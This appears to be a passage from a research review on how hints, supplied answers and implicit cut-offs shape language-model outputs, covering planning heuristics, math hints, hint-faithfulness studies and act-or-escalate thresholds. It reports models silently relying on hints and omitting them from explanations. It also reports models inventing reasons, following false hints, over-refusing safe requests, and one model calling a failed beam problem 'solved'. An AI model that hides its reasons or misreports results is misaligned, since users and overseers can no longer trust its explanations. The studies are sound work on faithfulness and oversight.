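Designers can build a system so that bad advice slows it down but never removes a solution. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues, 2026) used a planner that breaks a large task, such as mixing a set of cocktails, into smaller tasks until only single actions remain. A language model writes a short program that estimates how many actions each option still requires. The planner uses these estimates to decide what to explore next, but never to discard an option.

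The researchers tested whether hints would help a model write better estimates. In the hints for the cocktail problems, they told the model that the shot glasses are interchangeable, so the planner wastes time trying the same plan with each glass. They recommended adding large penalties that put the glasses in a fixed order of preference. These penalties make the planner try one glass before another without forbidding either.

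Gemini 3 Flash wrote 20 programs for each of six kinds of problem, once with the hints and once without. Counting the best program for each case, the programs written with hints and those written without each solved 134 of 150 cases. When the planner always followed the lowest estimate, the hints reduced the search in 102 of the 133 cases that both sets solved. The median reduction was 22%. Most of the benefit came from the cocktail problems and the planetary rover problems, where the search shrank by about two thirds. In a package delivery problem, the hints helped in only 1 of 12 cases.

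Hints might still help a planner solve more problems in other settings, even though the total didn't change here. The programs had already solved every cocktail and rover case without hints, so hints couldn't increase the number solved in the two areas with the largest savings. The hints also came from earlier development work on the same kinds of problem, and some cite results on specific test cases, so advice for an unfamiliar problem may be less accurate.

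### Step-by-step hints for small models

When advice goes straight into a model's reasoning, there may be no separate search to recover from bad advice. *HintMR* (Hossain, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, a series of hints for each mathematics problem. A solver model wrote a first step from the problem and the first hint, revised its work with each further hint, and then gave an answer.

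GPT-5.2 wrote the best hints. With them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 20 of 29 problems from the 2024 AIME competition, up from 6 without hints. A Llama model of similar size went from 0 to 13. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain these gains. The Qwen-based solver wrote slightly less with hints than without, and taking the most common of eight unaided answers brought no improvement.

However, the hints left the solver much less to do. GPT-5.2, which had the reference solution, divided each AIME problem into about 12 hints on average. The hints didn't include the answer, but they gave the approach and the order of the steps. The gain shows that the small models could carry out many of the steps once they had the approach, much as supplied formulas helped in medical calculation.

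For the 2025 AIME, GPT-5.2 had only the final answers, not worked solutions. Its hints raised the same solver's score from 2 to 3 out of 15. Hossain and colleagues also repeated the tests eight times with another solver. With hints, its average rose from 18.1% to 46.6% on the 2024 problems but fell from 9.2% to 8.3% on the 2025 problems. This suggests much of the help came from the worked solutions, although the 2025 problems may also have been harder, and there were only 15 of them.

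The researchers also trained a small model to write hints without seeing the solution. With its hints, the Qwen-based solver solved 10 of the 29 AIME problems from 2024, up from 6. Before this training, the small model's hints were often harmful. They reduced the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 56 to 40 out of 74 on mixed problems, and from 35 to 27 out of 75 on olympiad problems. The method has no step at which the solver can reject a hint, and after the first step the solver works from its own previous text and the next hint, so a bad hint can affect everything that follows.

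### Advice that stopped a useful check

In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, Roig (2025) found that similar advice helped on one database task and hurt the best model on another. In the easier task, a model had to count the large orders from one region. Many models guessed column names or made wrong assumptions about what the columns contained. Roig told the models to start by examining the *schema*, the description of the database's tables and columns, and changed an obscure column name to "REGION". After these changes, the average score across all models rose from 19.56 to 29.25 out of 30.

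The harder task had six questions about a similar database. Roig made the same changes and added a note that the answer is 0 if the requested company isn't in the data. The average rose only from 5.84 to 7.33, and the success rate of the strongest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B Instruct 2507, fell from 71.7% to 56.2% in one set of 240 attempts and from 67.9% to 58.8% in another.

Most of the new errors were in capitalization. The model usually copied a value such as "active" from the question when it had no advice, but with the advice it more often searched for "Active", as if following a naming convention, and found nothing. A schema lists the columns but doesn't show how their values are written.

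Looking at a few records would have revealed the difference. Without the advice, the model did this in 15 of 480 attempts, 93% of which succeeded, but with the advice it never did. This can explain only a small part of the decline, because the model lost 59 correct answers over the two sets. The capitalisation errors, which rose by 13% to 16%, explain much more of it.

Roig attributes both effects to the schema hint, but the experiment changed several things at once. The note about missing companies may also have contributed. Models had tended to distrust a result of zero, sometimes wrongly, and the note was meant to stop this. But a search for "Active" also returns zero, so the note may have made the model less suspicious of a wrong result.

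### What makes advice safe

Advice is safest when the system that receives it can overrule it. The planner could overrule its advice because the advice only changed the order of its search. CP-SAT can overrule a guess but not a constraint. A prompt writer can give a model similar freedom by writing that "active" is probably lower case and that the model should look at some records if a search finds nothing.

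It also helps to state when the advice holds. In the aisle, walking to the nearest item first always gives the shortest route if all the items are on the same side. Stating that condition would make it clear that the rule isn't reliable for items at −3, 2 and 9. Many of the programs in the Heuristic Trap study lacked such a condition. One common technique saves time by treating certain values as interchangeable, which is valid only if they are. Wang and colleagues report that the models rarely checked this, and that for each of the three models, accuracy fell on 33% to 46% of the MiniZinc problems in which it used one version of the technique.

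Finally, someone has to check the result for the property that matters. The models in that study could revise each program up to four times, but the feedback only covered whether the program ran, gave its output in the right format and finished in time. A program with a false constraint can pass all these tests, and may finish sooner because it has less to search. A knight's tour is easy to check, since a short program can follow the moves. A shortest route is harder to check, because the worker can collect every item on a route that isn't the shortest, such as the one of length 19. Showing that no shorter route exists takes a complete search or a proof, which is the work the rule of thumb was meant to avoid.

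## Supplied answers: accuracy gains, false hints and silent reliance

An answer hint is the extreme case of supplied information, because the model can complete the task by copying a letter, though it doesn't have to. The reference sheets in the beam and disk experiments came close to supplying the answer, since a model could read the verdict from the word "above".

### Copying, checking and working backwards

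The prompt for the account with 7 returned payments out of 200 might contain all the records and a colleague's incorrect judgment that the account should not be flagged. A model that *copies* answers "do not flag" without using the records. A model that *checks* calculates the 3.5% rate itself, then has to choose between its own result and the colleague's. A model that *works backwards* starts from "do not flag" and looks for reasons to support it. It might write that it counted only 6 returned payments, which is not above the limit.

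If the note had been right, all three models would have answered "flag". When a hint is false, a model that copies it or works backwards from it gives the hinted answer on both easy and hard questions, while a model that checks it should give that answer mostly on questions it can't solve. A model's explanation may show whether it copied or worked backwards, since an argument built to reach a false answer needs a false step. But a model can also copy the answer and then add an argument, so telling the two apart may take evidence from inside the model.

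A fall in accuracy can also understate how often a model follows false hints. A model with unaided accuracy a that always gives the hinted answer gains 1 − a from right hints and loses a from wrong ones. If its unaided accuracy is 18%, it can lose at most 18 points, even if it follows every false hint. Researchers therefore need to count how often the model gives the hinted answer as well as measure its accuracy.

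### Right and wrong answers in *Unspoken Hints*

In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 100 problems from each of four collections: the AIME competition, GSM-Hard (difficult grade-school problems), MATH-500 (advanced mathematics) and UniADILR (logic). Some prompts credited a supplied answer to the user's professor, while others presented it as restricted data that somebody had forgotten to delete. In the mathematics problems, the professor's hint was either the number itself or an expression with two or four operations that the model had to evaluate. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the written reasoning referred to the hint.

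These are the results for the professor's hints on GSM-Hard. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, then the percentage of replies that mentioned the hint.

| Hint | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68 / – | 68 / – |
| Right number | 74 / 0 | 89 / 11 |
| Right expression, two operations | 70 / 26 | 84 / 92 |
| Right expression, four operations | 71 / 39 | 85 / 89 |
| Wrong number | 73 / 0 | 45 / 63 |
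| Wrong expression, two operations | 52 / 21 | 31 / 89 |
| Wrong expression, four operations | 40 / 39 | 30 / 93 |

Correct hints helped most where a model had scored poorly without them. On AIME, the professor's number raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 18% to 48%, and the "restricted" number raised it to 71%. On the logic problems, the restricted answer doubled the accuracy of both models, from 34% to 69% for GPT-4o and from 41% to 87% for Gemini. The models mentioned the restricted answer in only 1% to 2% of those replies.

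Pure copying doesn't fit these results. Even with the restricted answer in the prompt, GPT-4o got 29% of its AIME problems wrong. With the professor's wrong number, its AIME accuracy was 19%, about the same as without a hint. A model that uses the hint only when it can't solve a problem itself would show this pattern, because right hints would raise its accuracy and wrong ones wouldn't lower it. But Marioriyad and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4o gave the wrong number from the hint, which would settle whether it works this way.

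Gemini's mentions of the professor's number also suggest that it did some checking. On GSM-Hard, it mentioned the number in 11% of replies when the number was right and 63% when it was wrong. A model that ignored the problem and copied the number couldn't tell whether it was right, so it should mention right and wrong numbers equally often. Wrong numbers still lowered Gemini's accuracy from 68% to 45%.

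Each condition has only 100 problems, so a difference of a few points could easily be chance, and both models are now several generations old. The accuracy figures also leave out replies in the wrong format, which matters a great deal in some conditions. On AIME, Gemini solved 50 problems without a hint and 22 when given the professor's wrong number. Its accuracy fell only from 68% to 63% because just 35 of its 100 replies were valid with the hint, compared with 73 without it. Perhaps it used up its 3,000 tokens trying to reconcile the hint with its own result.

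### Why models mention an expression more often than a number

Across the three mathematics collections, Gemini mentioned the professor's correct number in 0% to 11% of replies and a correct expression in 76% to 92%. GPT-4o mentioned the number in 0% to 4% and the expression in 7% to 39%.

A model can give a supplied number as its answer without writing anything about it. To use an expression such as 17 × 6 − 12, it must first work out that the value is 90, and if it does its arithmetic in writing, the calculation appears in the reply. GPT-4o-mini counted any engagement with the hint as a mention, so evaluating the expression was enough. The higher mention rate therefore shows that the hint took some work to use, but doesn't show that the model was more open about using it.

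Dhoot found a similar contrast in a 2026 replication of an earlier study, using 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The questions were multiple choice, and Dhoot kept only those that a model could usually answer. Simple hints gave a wrong option outright, while complex hints encoded it, for example as the letter (X + D) mod 4. Counting from A = 0, X is 23 and D is 3. Their sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hinted option is C.

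Simple hints increased the share of replies that silently gave the hinted option by 3 to 38 percentage points, with the largest increase for GPT-5.5. Complex hints increased it by 5 points at most. When models followed a complex hint, they usually wrote out the decoding. However, the experiment can't show whether the models that ignored complex hints were unable to decode them or unwilling to follow them. The difficulty of a hint also depends on the model. Unlike most of the others, Opus 4.8 could multiply multi-digit numbers without writing any steps, so it could use a harder hint without showing this in its reply.

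False expressions lowered accuracy more in *Unspoken Hints* than letter codes did in Dhoot's experiment. GPT-4o scored 73% on GSM-Hard when given a wrong number and 40% when given a wrong four-operation expression. The expressions may have had a larger effect because they look like part of the solution to an arithmetic problem, whereas a letter code is unrelated to the multiple-choice question.

### Hints on medical exam questions

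False hints had a much larger effect in a medical experiment. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave three models 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which are in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The hint flatly stated an answer, as in "Hint: the correct answer is B." The prompt asked for two to four sentences of reasoning and then a letter.

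| Percentage of questions | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without a hint | 91 | 89 | 87 |
| Correct with a right hint | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Correct with a wrong hint | 26 | 20 | 13 |
| Gave the wrong hinted answer | 74 | 80 | 85 |
| Mentioned a right hint | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentioned a wrong hint | 0 | 51 | 0 |

Right hints raised accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points, and wrong ones lowered it by 65 to 74. Hints therefore have to be right most of the time to improve accuracy overall. If hints are right with probability q, ChatGPT-5's expected accuracy is 1.00q + 0.26(1 − q), which exceeds its unaided 0.91 only when q is above about 0.88. For Claude and Gemini, the break-even point is about 0.86.

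The models could evidently answer most of these questions, so a lack of medical knowledge doesn't explain why they followed the wrong hints. Claude mentioned none of the right hints and about half of the wrong ones, so its replies must have depended on whether the hint fitted the question. Yet it followed wrong hints about 80% of the time, whether or not it mentioned them. Opus 5 did something similar when it wrote that a beam was beyond collapse and still reported the problem as "solved".

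The mention rates are probably too low. Afolabi and colleagues searched for phrases such as "based on the hint" and excluded replies that dismissed it with words like "despite". A reply containing "the answer is given as B" would not have counted. The short explanations also left little room to discuss the hint.

Genuine partial hints still leave much of the problem for the model to solve. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected puzzles from an internet forum where puzzle authors often add hints. Removing these hints lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 55% to 45% on 38 puzzles and Claude Opus 5.5's from 50% to 35% on 40. The differences are only four and six puzzles, so some of the effect could be luck. Even with the hints, the models failed on about half the puzzles, whereas a correct hint brought accuracy on the medical questions to almost 100%.

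### What models report about a hint

When a model doesn't mention a hint, it may not have used it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) accounted for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by asking each multiple-choice question with and without a hint and examining the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Many later studies follow the same paired design.

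Young applied the design to 12 open models, using only wrong hints, and found 10,276 switches. The share in which the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged 79% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 54% of those attributed to a Stanford professor and 36% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

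These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 75% of the hints in Young's experiment, almost twice its earlier rate, perhaps because the hints were more explicit and the criteria for acknowledgement broader. When Young classified the same replies in a second way, the overall rate rose from 70% to 83%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68% to 99%. A ten-point difference between two studies may therefore be due entirely to their methods.

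In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models suppress what they have recognised. A more benign explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn that the hint played a part.

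Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, gave 11 models wrong hints. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of replies, ranging from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for Qwen3-235B, which had far fewer trials than the others. When Mehta then asked whether they had noticed a hint, they answered yes in 99.4% of cases. These results are weaker evidence of concealment than they seem, because the 20.7% includes replies in which the model ignored the hint, and a model that can still read the question can find the hint when asked.

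Telling models to report any hints brought the reporting rate to 100%, but they were also counted as reporting a hint in 68.2% of cases without one. Some of these false reports may come from Mehta's keyword search, which looks for the word "hint" and could count a reply that says there are no hints. The instruction also lowered accuracy by 15.9 points and made models follow wrong hints more often.

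Asking a model for its reasons doesn't reliably reveal them. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of three open models, inserting a reason to leave out an obvious item, such as Einstein in a list of great scientists. The models usually left the item out. When asked why, they gave the inserted reason in 14% to 71% of cases if it was plausible and in 1% to 18% if it was extreme. Otherwise, they tended to make up another explanation.

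How a hint reaches a model also affects whether the model acknowledges using it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models…* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) studied hints about a user's preferences. All 15 models were less likely to write that they were tailoring the answer when the preference came from a tool, or when they had to infer it from something like an email.

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation that leaves out a hint is incomplete, not necessarily false. They found that allowing more output increased how often models mentioned the hint, to as much as 90% in some settings. Their objection is fair for results from very short explanations, such as the medical ones, but it is weaker when a model gives a false reason. In the payment example, an explanation that said "6 returned" for an account with 7 would be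 wrong, whereas omitting the colleague's note would only make it incomplete.

### When trusting a hint is rational

Following a hint may also be sensible. People rely on experts, and a model that often makes mistakes should give weight to a source that is usually right.

Suppose a question has four options. The model alone is right 40% of the time and the source 90%. Assume that their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. The model favours A and the source gives B. The probability of seeing this disagreement depends on which option is correct:

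- If A is correct, it is 0.4 × 0.1/3 = 0.013.
- If B is correct, it is 0.6/3 × 0.9 = 0.180.
- If C is correct, it is 0.6/3 × 0.1/3 = 0.007, and the same for D.

Before the model and the source give their answers, all four options are equally likely. The probability that B is correct is therefore 0.180 / (0.013 + 0.180 + 0.007 + 0.007), or about 87%. The model's own choice has a probability of about 6%, so the model should switch to B.

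More generally, let a be the model's chance of being right and r the source's. Switching to the source's answer is better when r(1 − a) > a(1 − r), which simplifies to r > a. Here a is the model's confidence on the specific question, not its average accuracy. If the model has worked out an answer and is 99% sure of it, it should keep that answer even when a source that is right 90% of the time disagrees.

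In the medical experiment, the models answered about 90% of the questions correctly without the supplied answer, so they should have followed only a source more accurate than that. The prompt stated the answer as a fact without saying where it came from. A model that assumed it came from the answer key had good reason to follow it, but the experiment can't show whether that assumption was reasonable. Having good reason to trust a source also doesn't justify leaving it out of the explanation. Nor does the objection make the accuracy score a measure of the model's own ability. In the example, a model that always copied the source would score 90%, whatever it could do alone.

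Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, came closest to testing the objection. They told four models that a source with a stated reliability had chosen a particular option. That option was always wrong. The table shows how often each model switched to it on questions the model had answered correctly without the hint.

| Stated reliability | 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
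| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma and Claude responded to the stated reliability, which is consistent with rational trust. Qwen didn't, and it followed an option that "a student guessed" almost as often as one that an expert chose (35% and 37%). GPT-5.4 mostly kept its own answer, but its unaided accuracy was only 46%, so by the rule above it may have relied too little on a 90% reliable source.

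Models also seem to rely on sources more when they are less certain of an answer. On English questions that were easy for the other three models, a model switched its answer in 6.6% of cases, compared with 27.8% on hard ones. This is consistent with rational trust, although some of the correct answers to hard questions were probably lucky guesses, which a model abandons easily.

Ravikiran and Vohra acknowledge that the experiment can't settle the matter. The prompts asked for a single letter, so the models had no chance to work through the question. The source described as 90% reliable was never right in the tests, and nobody measured how confident the models were. Wording is also a problem. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) audited a test of how easily models give in to users and found that the rate at which they gave in changed with the position of the formatting instruction.

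A better test would word the hints in several ways, make them right exactly as often as the prompt states, and estimate the model's confidence on each question from repeated runs without a hint. It would also vary whether the source tends to make the same mistakes as the model, because the calculation above assumes that it doesn't. If their errors are independent and the source is right 70% of the time, a rational model should switch to the hinted answer when it is 40% sure of its own and keep its own when it is 95% sure, while a model that copies hints would switch in both cases.

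## Unstated thresholds: the cut-off a model brings to the task

In the payment example, the rule always came with the data. Without the rule, a return rate of 3.5% isn't enough to decide whether to flag the account. A model can rank the account above one with a rate of 2%, but the decision requires a cut-off, and if the prompt doesn't contain one, the model has to use its own. Users rarely know what that cut-off is, and it can differ widely between models given the same information.

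### Telling cases apart and drawing the line

Suppose a bank is looking for fraudulent accounts. These tend to have higher return rates than honest ones, but the two groups overlap, so any cut-off will miss some fraud or flag some honest customers. With 1,000 accounts of each kind, three cut-offs might give these results:

| Cut-off | Fraudulent accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Accuracy | d′ | c |
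|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 977 | 500 | 74% | 2 | −1 |
| Middle | 841 | 159 | 84% | 2 | 0 |
| High | 500 | 23 | 74% | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns come from *signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study perception. Let H be the hit rate, here the share of fraudulent accounts that the bank flags, and F the false-alarm rate, the share of honest accounts that it flags. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.841) = 1 and z(0.977) = 2. Then

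d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The *sensitivity*, d′, measures how well a judge tells the two groups apart. The *criterion*, c, measures where the judge sets the cut-off, and is positive when the judge is reluctant to flag. For the high cut-off, d′ = 0 − (−2) = 2 and c = −½ (0 − 2) = 1. Sensitivity is the same in every row because moving the cut-off doesn't change how well return rates separate the groups. Accuracy is a poor guide to either number. It is 74% for both the low and the high cut-off, although the low one flags half the honest customers and the high one misses half the fraud.

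As Cacioli (2026) explains in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, changing the rewards for right and wrong answers moves the cut-off, c, while a fainter signal lowers sensitivity, d′. The best cut-off also depends on how common the signal is. If a judge learns that 80% of a set of texts are AI-written, rather than 50%, the odds that a text is AI-written rise from 1 to 4 before the judge reads it, and an ideal judge multiplies its odds for every text by 4. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested six open models on this kind of judgment before and after the training that turns them into assistants. All six adjusted their odds by less than the stated change warranted before that training, and most adjusted by more than it warranted afterward.

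*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of two models with nearly equal accuracy and opposite behaviour. On a test of when to call a tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have, so the two models need opposite corrections.

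Dong and colleagues wrote their own test questions, such as whether it is wise to use a humidifier in a very dry room. A rule computes how much closer the tool brings the room to normal, so the correct boundary is zero for every model. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a family of models, but size did not determine the criterion. Two releases of Mistral Small with the same number of parameters had criteria on opposite sides of zero. Of the 21 models whose criterion the researchers could measure well, 18 answered "Yes" too rarely. The researchers then reworded the questions so that "No" meant acting, and found that the shortage of "Yes" answers in four models came mostly from a preference for the word "No".

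Dong and colleagues also moved the criterion without a significant change in sensitivity, by training a model to imitate a copy of itself whose internal activations they had shifted. But a model's criterion on these questions didn't predict its criterion on three of four other tests, so a cut-off measured on one task may not hold on another.

Instructions, too, mostly move the criterion. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and recorded which requests the models refused. Refusing an unsafe request counted as a hit, and refusing a safe one counted as a false alarm. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and it was lower with the refusal prompts in all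 13 models. The effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent. At a d′ of 2.35, close to the averages in the study, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 raises refusals of unsafe requests from 73% to 81% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. In an evaluation with only unsafe requests, this change would look like better safety. Three of the models, including Claude Opus 5.5, were tested on only about 30 requests each, so their individual results are rough.

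The same distinction applies to scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared models that graded 977 essays from ENEM, the Brazilian school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B graded 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 189 points below them. With a pass mark of 600, an essay that people scored at 700 would typically pass with Llama and fail with Claude. The usual measures of rank agreement don't detect this difference, because two graders can put the essays in the same order and still disagree about who passes.

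### When to act and when to ask

A cut-off can be too high or too low only relative to a goal. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) studies a decision for which the best cut-off follows from two costs. A model makes a prediction, such as whether a lender will approve a loan application, and then either acts on it or *escalates*, passing the case to a person.

Let c_ℓ be the cost of the person's time and c_w the larger cost of acting on a wrong prediction. Acting on a correct one costs nothing. If the prediction is right with probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_w, and escalating always costs c_ℓ. The model should escalate when

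c_ℓ < (1 − p)c_w, which is the same as p < 1 − c_ℓ/c_w.

The best cut-off is therefore τ* = 1 − c_ℓ/c_w. If escalating has a loss of 1 and a mistake has a loss of 4, τ* = 1 − 1/4 = 75%. For a case with 60% accuracy, acting has an expected loss of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so the model should escalate. At 90%, acting has an expected loss of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so it should act. At exactly 75%, both choices have an expected loss of 1.

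The formula assumes that the person always gets the case right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops this assumption for a junior model that can ask a senior one for help. If the helper is right with probability q, the cut-off becomes q − c_ℓ/c_w in the notation above. With the same costs and a helper that is right 90% of the time, the cut-off falls from 75% to 65%, because asking is worth less.

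A model also needs an accurate estimate of p. If a model with a cut-off of 75% overestimates its accuracy by 10 points, it will act on every case above 65%. Nobody could distinguish this mistake from a lower cut-off by looking only at the model's decisions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju therefore put an accuracy figure in the prompt.

### The cut-offs of eight models

The study tested two models from each of four developers, either a smaller and a larger one or an older and a newer one. In the main tasks, which used records of real decisions, the models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person would prefer. Each case came with a *signal*, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The model first made its prediction, then chose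 whether to act on the prediction or escalate the case. The basic prompt did not mention costs, so the model had an accuracy figure but no rule for using it.

All eight models escalated less often as the stated accuracy rose, but their escalation rates differed greatly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and took the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% as the model's implicit threshold. The last column below inverts the formula for τ* to give the ratio of mistake cost to escalation cost that would make each threshold right.

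| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini come from the same developer and generation, but their thresholds differ by 38 points. GPT-5-nano escalates as if a mistake cost eleven times as much as a person's time, and GPT-5-mini as if it cost twice as much. Size doesn't explain the differences, since the larger model is more cautious in the Qwen pair and less cautious in the GPT pair.

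The impossible values come from the straight line. Suppose a model escalates 90% of cases at a stated accuracy of 60%, and 70% at an accuracy of 90%. The line falls 2 points for every 3 points of accuracy, so it reaches 50% at an accuracy of 120%. No prediction can be that accurate, so the value means only that, according to the line, the model would escalate most cases even if it were certain to be right. Small changes in the data also move the crossing point a long way when the line is nearly flat, and several models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily. Differences of a few points in the table therefore mean little, but a difference of 38 points is hard to dismiss.

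The thresholds also vary by subject. In an extra test with moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, Qwen3.5-9B escalated 68% of cases, although its predictions were right 61% of the time. With a cut-off of 56%, it should have acted on most of them.

To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers removed the accuracy signal and found which stated accuracy had produced the same escalation rate. This assumes that a model's cut-off stays the same without the signal. The resulting self-estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while the models' average accuracies were between 75% and 80%. Self-estimates did not predict how often models escalated, since Mixtral was the most overconfident model and still escalated more than most. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its true 78% only because opposite errors cancelled out, with underestimates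 of up to 38 points on loans and overestimates of up to 27 on toxic comments.

### What the wrong cut-off costs

Suppose a model's accuracy is spread evenly across cases from 50% to 100%, and the right cut-off is 75%. A model with a cut-off of 56% acts on the cases between 56% and 75%, which it should escalate. These cover 19 of the 50 points in the range, or 38% of cases. A model with a cut-off of 91% escalates the cases between 75% and 91%, which it should handle itself. These cover 16 points, or 32% of cases.

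These shares overstate the damage, because many of the wrong decisions lie close to 75%, where acting and escalating cost almost the same. If escalating costs 1 and the cost ratio is 4, the best policy costs 0.75 per case on average. The low cut-off raises this to 0.89 (about 19% more) and the high one to 0.85 (about 14% more).

The low cut-off does much more harm when mistakes are expensive. If a mistake costs 20 times as much as escalating, the right cut-off is 95%. The model with a cut-off of 56% then decides 78% of cases wrongly, and its decisions cost about four times as much as the best policy. The model with a cut-off of 91% decides 8% of cases wrongly.

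### Stating the costs and training the rule

A developer can tell a model what mistakes cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added a sentence to the prompt stating that acting on a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. They also varied how much the model could reason before deciding. The table shows how often two models made the best choice for a cost ratio of 4.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
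|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The first and third rows don't measure how well a model follows a rule, since those prompts never mentioned a cost ratio. A model that used a 90% cut-off for escalating in those conditions would lose points without having ignored anything it was told. The second row is more informative because the prompt gave the cost ratio and the accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B still barely changed its decisions until it could also reason. The prompt didn't give the cut-off of 75%, so the model had to work it out or compare the two costs, and reasoning gave it the chance to do so. However, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering difficult questions even when the stated penalty made it better to abstain.

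The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked solutions. Each solution took the accuracy from the signal, subtracted it from 100% to get the error rate, multiplied this by the cost ratio, and compared the result with 1. The training used three of the four tasks and cost ratios from 2 to 50. Afterwards the model made the best choice in every test but one, in which both choices cost the same. The tests included the film task, which the model had not seen in training.

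When the researchers removed the signal, the share of best choices fell from 100% to about 84%. The model still followed the procedure and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. These figures were too optimistic on average. The mistake was harmless at a cost ratio of 50, where the cut-off is 98% and the model escalated anyway, and at a ratio of 2, where the cut-off is 50% and it acted anyway. At a ratio of 4, however, an invented 80% leads the model to act on cases it should escalate, and its accuracy there fell to between 48% and 68%. Fine-tuning had taught the model how to turn an accuracy figure into a decision, but it still needed to be given the figure. This weakness is hard to see in the overall score of 84%, because the test included so many cost ratios at which almost any figure would lead to the best choice.

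### Vague words as hidden cut-offs

Many instructions use a word in place of a number. To follow "Flag accounts whose return rate has risen significantly", a model has to choose a cut-off for "significantly". Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, measured how one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, turns such words into numbers. Tabach told the model that architects should spend slightly, moderately or drastically more time on innovation, and the model had to set the new share of their time. Tabach tried ten words, 30 times each.

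The ten words produced only five distinct median values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%. "Moderately" gave 45%, which is lower than "slightly". The stronger words gave 60%, 65% or 70%, and both "drastically" and "dramatically" gave 70%.

In a second experiment, the prompt also stated the current share. When that share was 0% or 5%, the model's answers for weak and strong words were about 40 percentage points apart. At 50%, they were 5 points apart, and at 75%, the model answered 80% for all ten words. Overall, the current share explained far more of the variation in the model's answers than the word did.

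When the share started at 89%, near the maximum, the model left the allocation unchanged in 121 of 300 runs. Its responses in those runs usually stated that the shares had to add up to 100%. The weak words always led to a small increase, several strong words never led to an increase, and "drastically" usually raised the share to its limit.

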